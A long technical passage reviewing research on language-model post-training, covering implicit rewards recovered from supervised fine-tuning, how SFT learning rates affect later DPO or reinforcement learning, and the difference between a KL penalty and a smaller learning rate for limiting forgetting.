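The team trained four base models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public dataset of answers written by language models, and reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with the SFT model's on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and the LIMA prompts. GSIL, like SPIN, learns from demonstrations plus the model's own samples. The table gives the average percentage win rate over SFT on the three tests, so 50 means no improvement.

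| Base model | SPIN | GSIL | Reward paid only at the end | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Value terms restored | No checkpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.8 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 60.3 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.3 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 49.2 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE, which uses demonstrations alone, had the highest win rate for every model on every test. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it improved on SFT by between 0.22 and 0.46 points. However, the win rates are not corrected for length, and judges of this kind tend to pick longer answers.

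The ablation in the last column, which removes the checkpoint, is the most informative part of the experiment. According to the theory, the SFT model's log-probability is already a valid form of the task reward, and the checkpoint is added to stabilise training. But without the checkpoint, the trained models lost to plain SFT on average and scored below it on MT-Bench in all four cases, so the useful signal was in the difference between two stages of SFT.

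That difference is itself an implicit reward, with the halfway checkpoint as its reference model. Maximising it amounts to extrapolation. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ towards the SFT model, the best policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose SFT had taken A to 80% by the halfway point and to 90% by the end. With $\lambda=1$, reinforcement learning would take it to 95.3%, past the frequency in the demonstrations. Li, Vu and colleagues set the KL weight to only $10^{-5}$, so their small learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ probably limits the change more than the KL penalty does. Their finding that the halfway checkpoint worked best also fits this account. An early checkpoint gave a noisy signal, and a late one was too similar to the final model.

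The method's advantage over giving the whole reward at the end is also weaker evidence for token-level rewards than it looks. Without discounting, the two versions have the same expected gradient, because the rewards a response has already received do not depend on the next token. Giving the reward token by token only reduces noise in the gradient. This reduction evidently matters for Mistral, but it would also help if the token rewards assigned credit wrongly.

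Li, Vu and colleagues give an example in which the recovered reward assigns credit sensibly. In a word problem about overtime pay, they changed a correct multiplication by 1.2 to one by 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. A single hand-edited example can't show how often this works.

Restoring the value terms lowered every win rate, by 1.8 to 8.9 points. The log-sum-exp estimates that Wang and colleagues hope to use therefore made training worse here, and Li, Vu and colleagues call them noisy. But correct values could also have lowered the win rates, because they make the sums for early tokens larger and more variable.

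### The guarantees behind it

The formal guarantees add little support. Li, Vu and colleagues' bound on the reward's error requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which their proof that SFT is IQ-Learn omits. Without that penalty, no finite reward is optimal against a policy that differs from the expert, because scaling up a reward that favors the expert always improves the objective.

Another problem with the proof of the bound is that it assumes the policy matches the expert exactly at the solution. With a strongly convex reward regulariser $\psi$, the conditions for a solution would then require $\nabla\psi(r^*)=0$, so the ideal reward $r^*$ would minimise $\psi$ whatever the expert did. If $\psi$ is the squared size of the reward, $r^*$ is zero everywhere. Measuring the policy's distance from the regularised solution instead of from the expert repairs the bound, but the bound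 then no longer describes ordinary SFT.

A second result guarantees that a gain $m$ in the recovered reward yields a gain in the true reward of at least

$$m-2H\max_{s,a}\left|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\right|$$

for responses of $H$ tokens. At the experiment's limit of 1,024 tokens, an error of only 0.01 per token could subtract about 20 from the guaranteed gain. The experiments have to carry the argument.

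### How implicit rewards generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two kinds of reward model. An explicit one adds a linear layer to a language model and uses that layer to compute a score from the model's internal representation of a finished answer. An implicit one uses $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward.

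In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing. Training had therefore led them to rank the wrong paraphrase higher.

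Larger tests used six models of one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
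| RewardMATH | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models fail mainly when the wording changes, but they did better than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for that advantage to future work.

They attribute the failures to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of alternatives, including synonyms. An explicit model scores the internal representation, which can be similar for two sentences with no words in common. In a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed representations, they prove that an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50%.

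Razin and colleagues also test a rival explanation, close to the one Swamy and colleagues give for DPO's weaker results, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models judged 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than explicit ones, but did not write a single correct cycle, so a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty may still explain why policies trained by DPO do worse.

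All of these implicit models learned from comparisons, so the numbers do not transfer directly to SFT. The mechanism should, because SFT uses the same softmax. Suppose the base model gives 40% to A, 40% to a paraphrase of A, and 20% to a wrong answer B. If SFT on A raises only A's logit until A reaches 90%, the paraphrase falls to 6.7% and B to 3.3%. Both fall by a factor of six, so the correct paraphrase gets the same implicit reward as the wrong answer, $-1.792\beta$. A real network shares weights between similar sentences, which may help, but SFT data has no rejected answers to mark B as wrong.

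### Rewards found inside language models

The results of Li, Xu and colleagues are more favourable. In *Generalist Reward Models*, they treat the logits of any trained language model as Q-values and compute from them, without further training, what they call an endogenous reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the proof assumes the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is a strong assumption for text collected from the web.

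On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%, and the best of the specially trained reward models it was compared with averaged 70.1%. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat, against 71.2% for the next best. It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where the best trained models reached 62.1% and 59.4%.

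This is good evidence that a language model's probabilities can help judge answers, but weak evidence about SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also undergone preference training, which directly teaches a model which of two answers is better. Also, in their theory, ranking complete answers to the same prompt by this reward is the same as ranking them by likelihood, because the value terms cancel.

In practice, Li, Xu and colleagues weight early tokens more heavily, with different settings for different benchmarks. On RM-Bench the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03. For reinforcement learning it falls by 5% per token with no lower limit, so the hundredth token counts for about 0.6% as much as the first. The final answer to a long mathematics problem then has almost no direct effect on the score. Unequal weights also stop the value terms from cancelling, so the score depends on the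 free constants in the logits. Li, Vu and colleagues, by contrast, got the highest win rates without discounting later tokens.

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model without instruction tuning, on its own endogenous reward. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. More than a third of the total gain came from one test, Minerva, where the score rose from 12.1% to 22.8%. In the example they give, the original model starts writing Python code partway through, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution.

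Li, Xu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on this reward improves the worst-case error bound from quadratic to linear in response length. But the policy in the theorem, which maximises the undiscounted reward, always gives the answer that is most likely under the original model. Adding the entropy bonus that the derivation assumes would return the original model unchanged. The reward therefore helps by concentrating the model on answers that were already likely. Li, Xu and colleagues note that repeating the process gains nothing, and that a model could reinforce its own biases this way.

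### A test that could separate the views

A decisive experiment would compare a base model with the same model after SFT on demonstrations and no preference training. Researchers would collect other models' correct and incorrect answers to new problems and paraphrase each one. They would then measure how often the correct answer scores higher under the base model's log-probability, the SFT model's log-probability, and the log-ratio between them, with and without dividing by length.

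If SFT learns a reward that goes beyond imitation, the log-ratio should pick the correct answer more often than either model's log-probability alone, even after paraphrasing. If the SFT model's log-probability does just as well, calling the log-ratio a reward adds nothing to describing SFT as maximum likelihood.

A similar control would clarify the gains from Dense-Path REINFORCE. Mitchell and colleagues' method of adding log-ratios at generation time could push the SFT model further from its halfway checkpoint without any reinforcement learning. If that produced the same win rates, the gains would come from extrapolating from the two checkpoints. Another experiment could train an explicit reward model to tell the demonstrations from the SFT model's own answers, then run the same reinforcement learning with it. Both rewards would be learned from the same demonstrations, so a clear win for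 the explicit model would mean that the implicit reward leaves out useful information the demonstrations contain.

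## Whether a smaller learning rate gives a better start for preference training

The advice to lower the SFT learning rate is based on experiments. Wang and colleagues claim that a smaller rate hardly changes the SFT model's scores but makes the model a better starting point for DPO. They tested this on two models, with one lower rate for each.

### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues ran SFT on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with UltraChat-200K, then trained the resulting models with either DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of better and worse answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) replaces DPO's implicit reward with roughly an answer's average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model.

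Wang and colleagues cut the SFT learning rate from 2e-5 to 5e-6 for Llama and 1e-6 for Mistral, and left the DPO and SimPO settings unchanged. The table gives each score at the usual rate and then at the lower one. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, are percentage win rates decided by a language-model judge. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

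| Model and stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 5.8 → 6.3 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 2.7 → 3.3 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 17.3 → 19.4 | 14.2 → 16.2 | 19.7 → 21.1 | 6.8 → 7.0 |
| Mistral, SFT only | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 3.7 | 1.6 → 3.1 | 5.4 → 5.7 |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 15.6 → 21.5 | 12.5 → 16.7 | 11.7 → 21.6 | 6.3 → 6.5 |

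The SFT models barely differ, but every DPO score is higher when SFT used the lower learning rate. The gains are modest for Llama and large for Mistral, whose Arena-Hard score nearly doubles.

SimPO's results are mixed. With Llama, the length-controlled win rate rose from 23.5% to 28.5%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.0 to 6.6. With Mistral, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 22.9% to 24.0%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues mark the increases in their table but don't discuss the fall in the Arena-Hard score.

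The fall also reverses the order of the two methods. At the usual rate, SimPO beat DPO by 10.9 points on Arena-Hard with Mistral (Meng, Xia and Chen had reported a lead of 6.2). At the lower rate, DPO leads by 6.7 points. Which method does better on this test therefore depends on the SFT model they start from.

Comparing SimPO with DPO could in principle help explain why the lower rate works, but the results for Llama and Mistral conflict and don't settle the question. SimPO uses the SFT model only as a starting point, while DPO also uses it as a reference model. If the lower rate helped mainly by providing a better reference model, SimPO should gain little from it. Llama gained more with SimPO than with DPO (5.0 points against 2.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2), but Mistral gained less (1.1 against 4.2 on the raw win rate).

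The headline result also has an arithmetic problem. Wang and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 25% and illustrate the absolute gain with a rise from 15.6% to 21.5%, but that rise is a relative improvement of 38%. The percentage and the example may come from different methods, because elsewhere they attach the 25% to Mistral in a sentence about SimPO, and a gain of six points would be 25% of SimPO's baseline of 24.1%. The 25% figure remains in the NeurIPS abstract.

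### How much of the gain comes from the learning rate

Wang and colleagues trained their low-rate models in OpenRLHF and compared them with SFT, DPO and SimPO checkpoints that Meng, Xia and Chen had released. They evaluated both sets in the same environment, which matters because these benchmarks are sensitive to software versions. But the two sets may also differ in learning-rate schedule, conversation formatting or other training details. Retraining the 2e-5 baseline in OpenRLHF would have removed this doubt, and the failure to do so is the most serious gap in the experiment.

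Chance could more easily explain Llama's gain after DPO than Mistral's. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If we treat each as an independent win or loss, the difference between two models with these win rates has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Llama's gain of 2.1 points is then about one standard error, and Mistral's gain of 5.9 is about three. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same prompts.

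That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated seeds. Repeating runs is feasible, at least for small models. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, using five seeds for each variant and identical infrastructure.

The experiment tested only two rates per model, so it also can't show where the best rate lies or whether the benefit grows steadily as the rate falls. The reduced rate is a quarter of the usual one for Llama and a twentieth for Mistral, so Mistral's larger gain could come from the larger cut or from the model. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the two reduced rates. If they chose the rates based on AlpacaEval 2 scores, the reported gains will be somewhat too high.

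Wang and colleagues found that DPO results plateaued after about 150 steps of SFT. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that moving far from the base model harms DPO, since later checkpoints should then make worse starting points. But they don't give the learning rate for that run, and the harm may only appear at high rates.

### The settings of the second stage

Using the same DPO settings for every SFT model may favour one model over another. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of DPO learning rate and $\beta$, and rated them with Elo scores, which come from pairwise comparisons. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination scored about 295 points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was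 only 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model.

The best settings also depended on the preference data. When Mahadik and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoints but replaced their usual preference data with UltraFeedback, the combination of settings that had been best of nine became the worst at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. They didn't test whether a different SFT checkpoint has a similar effect, but it probably has some, since DPO measures every change against that checkpoint.

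Wang and colleagues carried over the second-stage settings from the higher-rate configuration, so if those settings suited either SFT model better, it was more likely the baseline. This probably strengthens their case, since retuning DPO for the low-rate models could have widened the gap. The lack of retuning could also explain SimPO's collapse on Arena-Hard, if SimPO needed different settings when starting from the low-rate models.

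Mahadik and colleagues also varied the SFT learning rate, from 1e-6 to 5e-4. No moderate rate was best across all model sizes and types of benchmark, and 5e-4 was clearly too high. But they scored these models after SFT, before any DPO, and always started DPO from the model trained at 3e-5. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the difference between learning rates hardly showed until after DPO, so a sweep scored only after SFT could miss it.

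The length of training also matters. Mahadik and colleagues ran SFT for about 30,400 steps, so even their lowest learning rate, 1e-6, would let a weight move by about 0.03 if the rate were constant. One pass over UltraChat-200K allows as much movement at 2e-5, the rate that Wang and colleagues consider too high.

Varying both stages together would take a modest amount of compute. Mahadik and colleagues used 169 hours of H100 GPU time to run all nine DPO combinations on UltraFeedback with the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating those runs from four SFT checkpoints would take about 680 GPU hours, or three and a half days on eight GPUs, plus time for SFT and evaluation. Mahadik and colleagues leave this joint search to future work.

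### Training on both losses at once

Running SFT and DPO together would avoid the choice of starting point. Wang and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

They adjusted $\lambda$ during training according to how often the model ranked the better answer above the worse one. They tried several schedules for $\lambda$, and all gave poor results.

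As printed, their rule halves $\lambda$ when the accuracy minus a target is below a tolerance $\delta$, and doubles it otherwise. This weakens DPO whenever the model ranks too few pairs correctly, which is when DPO should count for more. The rule makes sense if they meant the absolute difference, because when the accuracy is below the target, $\lambda$ then grows until the accuracy is within $\delta$ and shrinks after that. The failure is informative only if they ran the version with the absolute difference.

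When they alternated between quarters of the SFT and DPO data instead, the length-controlled win rate went from 4.9% to 8.1% in the first DPO stage, from 4.6% to 11.9% in the second, from 4.8% to 13.3% in the third, and from 5.1% to 5.0% in the fourth. Each SFT stage after the first took the win rate back to about 5%.

The learning rates may be partly responsible. A quarter of UltraChat-200K takes about 390 SFT steps, and a quarter of UltraFeedback takes about 120 DPO steps. At the usual rates of 2e-5 for SFT and 5e-7 for DPO, an SFT stage could move a weight about 130 times as far as a DPO stage. With SFT at 1e-6, the ratio would be about 6.5. Wang and colleagues don't report which SFT rate they used here. If SFT harms preference training because its rate is large, lowering the rate should preserve more of DPO's gains between rounds. Running SFT at a lower rate would have tested their view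 directly.

They explain the failures with the "squeezing effect" from Ren and Sutherland's work on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning. The effect follows from the softmax. Suppose a model gives 70% to answer A, 25% to C and 5% to B, and training pushes down B. The gradient step lowers B's logit by an amount proportional to $1-0.05$ and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so A's rises by 0.7 for every 0.25 that C's rises. With a step size of 1, A goes to 80.6%, C to 18.3% and B to 1.1%. C loses probability even though no example marked it as bad, and A, the most likely answer, gains what B and C lose.

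Wang and colleagues suggest that the SFT loss weakens this effect by restoring probability to the regions where DPO lowers it. This interpretation fits their results, but there is also a simpler explanation. UltraChat's demonstrations may be worse than the answers DPO favours, so that imitating them again makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues come close to this explanation when they suggest that combining the losses might work better on tasks where the demonstrations are optimal.

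Other researchers have had more success with mixing. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that running the two stages in sequence can be suboptimal when both losses matter. Its two methods, ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, switch between the losses during training. With Llama 3 8B, they beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and raised the win rate by up to 31% on a dataset of human preferences. So the conflict that Wang and colleagues met can be avoided, but these methods aim to balance the losses rather than to get the highest chat score. Meng, Xia and Chen found that adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' experience.

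### When reinforcement learning is the second stage

Developers often start the next stage of training from the SFT checkpoint with the best score. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, tuned its DPO settings for a paraphrase-detection task from the best SFT checkpoint, which came after nine passes over the data. The largest body of evidence against this habit comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics.

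In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes over it, then trained each model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests before and after GRPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct in one setting, accuracy before GRPO explained 43% of the variance in accuracy after it.

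With Mistral NeMo 12B, accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four passes over the same data, but accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. With Qwen3 4B, repeated SFT greatly improved the SFT score but made the final model worse. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly but led to lower final scores than training on a random sample.

Some repetition can still help, though. Kang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of SFT compute, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The best final model therefore comes from a moderate amount of SFT, less than the amount that gives the best SFT score.

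They found two better predictors: the loss on held-out SFT examples and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. The held-out loss eventually rises as training repeats the same data, even while test accuracy is still improving. The table compares both predictors with ordinary SFT accuracy. Rank correlation measures how well each predictor orders the final models, and $R^2$ measures how well a line fitted on some models predicts the scores of the others.

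| Predictor | Llama, rank correlation | Mistral, rank correlation | Llama, $R^2$ | Mistral, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

A simple example shows why pass@64 should help. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first is more accurate, 50% against 30%, but GRPO can't improve it because all the answers in a group get the same reward. For the second model, a group of 16 samples contains at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time, so it can learn from nearly every problem.

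These fits use only 16 models for Llama and 10 for Mistral, and the $R^2$ values for Mistral are very uncertain. Kang and colleagues also report the best of at least four reinforcement learning runs per SFT model, which shows what a starting point can achieve rather than what a single run would typically give. Still, pass@64 also outperforms SFT accuracy when they compare different SFT datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 against about 0.70.

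This may not support a lower learning rate. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues report that repeating fewer examples, using a larger rate, or both, raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.75% after SFT but led to smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Because they changed the rate together with the number of passes, the result can't be attributed to the rate. Elsewhere they give a single SFT rate of 1e-5, and they mostly measured the harm from repeating data.

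Their results also fit the view that SFT is only maximum likelihood. A rising held-out loss is overfitting, which one can predict without considering an implicit reward or distance from the base model. Their GRPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the SFT model affected the outcome only as a starting point.

Kang and colleagues did not test DPO, so a developer can't assume that the same predictors work for it. DPO learns from answers already in its dataset, so the model doesn't have to sample a good answer to learn from one. DPO's held-out loss predicts benchmark performance poorly. When Mahadik and colleagues compared DPO settings, the rank correlation between this loss and their benchmark averages was between 0.10 and 0.18, and for the smallest model the setting with the lowest loss gave the worst chat scores.

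The choice of SFT loss can also raise a model's score after SFT while reducing its gain from later training. *PriFT* (2026) compares several SFT methods as starting points for reinforcement learning. One of them, DFT, produced a better SFT model than ordinary SFT but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16. The paper's own method, which uses the pretrained model's predictions to guide SFT, reached an average accuracy of 47.65% on Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning, about five points above the best of the other methods. A model can therefore score well after SFT and still be a good starting point.

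A similar mismatch occurs in pretraining, but there it favours the higher learning rate. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the pretraining loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after SFT when the pretraining rate stayed constant after its initial warm-up. This result supports judging each stage by the finished model, but not a general rule that smaller rates make better starting points.

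When reinforcement learning comes next, SFT also has to teach the model enough to succeed sometimes. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on synthetic tasks that required combining several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, complete solutions began to appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. If the SFT learning rate were too low for the model to learn to produce any complete solutions, reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward.

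## Whether a small learning rate stands in for the missing penalty

The advice to lower the SFT learning rate could be sound even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the KL term limits the size of each policy update, and that smaller steps should compensate because SFT has lost this term. They infer this from the importance of step limits in reinforcement learning, not from their theorem.

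The inference confuses two uses of KL divergence. Trust-region methods limit the divergence between the policies just before and just after an update. A KL penalty penalizes the policy's divergence from a fixed reference model, however many updates produced it. A small learning rate resembles a limit on each update, but SFT lacks a penalty on the total divergence from the reference model.

A lower learning rate might still help a model keep its earlier abilities. It might keep the model closer to the base model, as the missing penalty would. It might act as implicit regularisation, where the training process favours some solutions over others that fit the demonstrations equally well. Or it might move the weights in a better direction, so that the model learns more of the new task for the same drift from the base model.

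### How KL grows as the weights change

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of the reference model and $\Delta$ for the change that training makes to them. When the change is small,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0+\Delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)^\top\big]$$

where the average runs over prompts and the reference model's own answers. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities react to each combination of weight changes. The approximation has no linear term because the KL is zero at $\Delta=0$ and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero.

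Moving a quarter as far in the same direction therefore cuts the KL about sixteenfold. In the two-answer example with a 50/50 base model, suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of A. Reaching 90% takes a change of 2.197 in that weight and gives a KL from the base model of 0.511. A quarter of that change takes A to 63.4% and gives a KL of 0.037, about a fourteenth as much. The SFT loss has already made half of its total fall by then, so early movement lowers the loss substantially while adding little KL.

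Wang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for Llama and a twentieth for Mistral. If the weight changes had shrunk in proportion and kept the same direction, the KL would have fallen about 16-fold for Llama and 400-fold for Mistral. Their main results give benchmark scores but not the KL. A 400-fold drop would be surprising, though, because Mistral's scores right after SFT were slightly higher at the lower rate.

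Lowering the learning rate need not shrink the weights' movement proportionally, because training slows down as it approaches a minimum. Suppose SFT has to move the weights equally far in two directions to reach the minimum. The loss has a curvature of 10 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the shallow one, and the Fisher matrix has the same values. Plain gradient descent in small steps covers a fraction $1-e^{-hT}$ of the distance in each direction, where $h$ is the curvature and $T$ is the learning rate times the number of steps.

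With $T=1$, training closes over 99.9% of the steep gap and 9.5% of the shallow one. At a quarter of the learning rate, it closes 91.8% and 2.5%. This reduces the KL by only 16%, because nearly all of the KL comes from the steep direction, where training has almost finished. A KL penalty with $\beta=1$ would stop the model halfway in both directions and cut the KL by about 75%. Unlike a KL penalty, which limits any change in the model's behaviour, a small learning rate mostly limits changes that barely reduce the loss.

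### Why β is not a learning rate

In Wang and colleagues' final formula, the log-probability of the demonstrations has the coefficient $\beta$. With plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss by $\beta$ is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $\beta$, which might suggest that the rate can take over the coefficient's job. Adam removes this equivalence. Scaling every gradient by $\beta$ changes its step to

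$$\alpha\,\frac{\beta\hat m}{\sqrt{\beta^2\hat v}+\epsilon}=\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and $\beta=0.01$, a weight whose gradient stays around $10^{-3}$ takes a step only 0.1% smaller than before. Only weights with gradients near $10^{-6}$ or below slow down noticeably.

Adam does not cancel $\beta$ in a real KL penalty, because $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty's gradient relative to the gradient from the demonstrations. Near the reference model, the penalty's gradient is $\beta F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and $\Delta$ is the change in parameters from the reference model. This gradient grows as the model moves away, and training settles where it balances the gradient from the demonstrations. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the whole step but does not change where the two gradients balance.

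The difference matters in long training runs. *GAIN* (2026) reports tests with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. At a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting when training on a single domain, training on eight domains in sequence caused average forgetting of 10.2%, measured by how badly the model predicted text. *GAIN* concludes that the problem is structural and that tuning the learning rate won't remove it. A penalty anchored to the original model would have opposed the drift more strongly as it grew.

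### How much earlier ability a lower rate preserves

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They fine-tuned three models of three to four billion parameters on MedCalc, which has about 10,000 worked medical calculations based on patient notes. For each run they kept the checkpoint that did best on the medical task, then tested it on general abilities such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent.

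| Training | Medical task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| SFT at 5e-6 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| SFT at 5e-6 with a penalty on weight change | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| SFT at 5e-6, then averaged with the original weights | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| SFT at 1e-6 | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the medical task score by 2.4 points but left general ability 31 points higher than the larger rate did. Gemma 3 4B, however, did slightly better on the medical task at the lower rate.

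The other two rows help to separate the explanations. Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with the original weights shortens the distance it has moved but keeps the direction. If a low learning rate only shortened the distance, the averaged model should perform like the low-rate model. But for all three models tested, the low rate gave better results than averaging on both measures. A different mix of old and new weights would give different scores, but to match the low-rate model it would have to both recover most of the medical skill and preserve more general ability.

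L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared distance between the new and original weights, hardly helped. This counts against an explanation based on weight distance, although a stronger penalty might have done more. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), when Qwen3-4B learned Galician, its general scores fell by an average of 18.6 points with the same kind of penalty, compared with 14.3 points with ordinary SFT.

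A small rate reduced that fall to 0.7 points in the Galician experiment, but it hurt task performance more than on MedCalc. SFT won or tied 89.0% of comparisons with the original model at the usual rate and 77.5% at the small one. For another model in the same experiment, the small rate lowered the win-tie rate only from 97.0% to 94.0%, and general scores fell by 1.8 points instead of 8.5.

These results don't establish a learning rate that is safe in every setting. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports learning-rate sweeps in which the effect depended on the model and the new task, and changing the rate altered both which abilities suffered and how much.

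### Comparing models at the same SFT loss

A model trained at a low learning rate may retain more only because it has learned less. To rule this out, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models at the same SFT training loss. They trained four base models with one billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on a dataset of conversations, running each model at several rates until it overfitted. They kept the rate constant after a warm-up so that the schedule would not confound the comparison, and tested general ability on six tasks during training.

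Every model lost some general ability, but at any given training loss, models trained at lower learning rates had lost less. Models with the same training loss had the same average implicit reward on the demonstrations, because that average equals the fall in the SFT loss. The average therefore can't explain why some of these models kept more general ability than others.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how far training had rotated the models' internal representations. They recorded each model's activations on the same text, found the directions in which the activations varied most, and calculated the average angle between the base model's directions and the fine-tuned model's. At equal loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger angles. This ordering appeared early in training, when the angles were growing fastest.

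They began their explanation by evaluating models at points between the weights before and after each of the first 100 updates. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the step, while the fall in the loss tapered off. Suppose a step of size $\alpha$ rotates the representations by $\alpha$ units and reduces the loss by $\alpha-\tfrac12\alpha^2$. A step of 1 reduces the loss by 0.5, so it produces 2 units of rotation per unit of loss reduction. A step of 0.25 reduces the loss by about 0.22, so it produces about 1.14. The larger step therefore rotates the representations 75% more for the same reduction in loss, provided that rotations from successive steps add up and don't cancel.

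A theorem by Lin and colleagues has a similar form. For a fixed improvement $\Delta_\star$ on the new task, they bound the rise in loss on text that the model already predicts well:

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\; k_1\Delta_\star+k_2\Delta_\star^2\lambda$$

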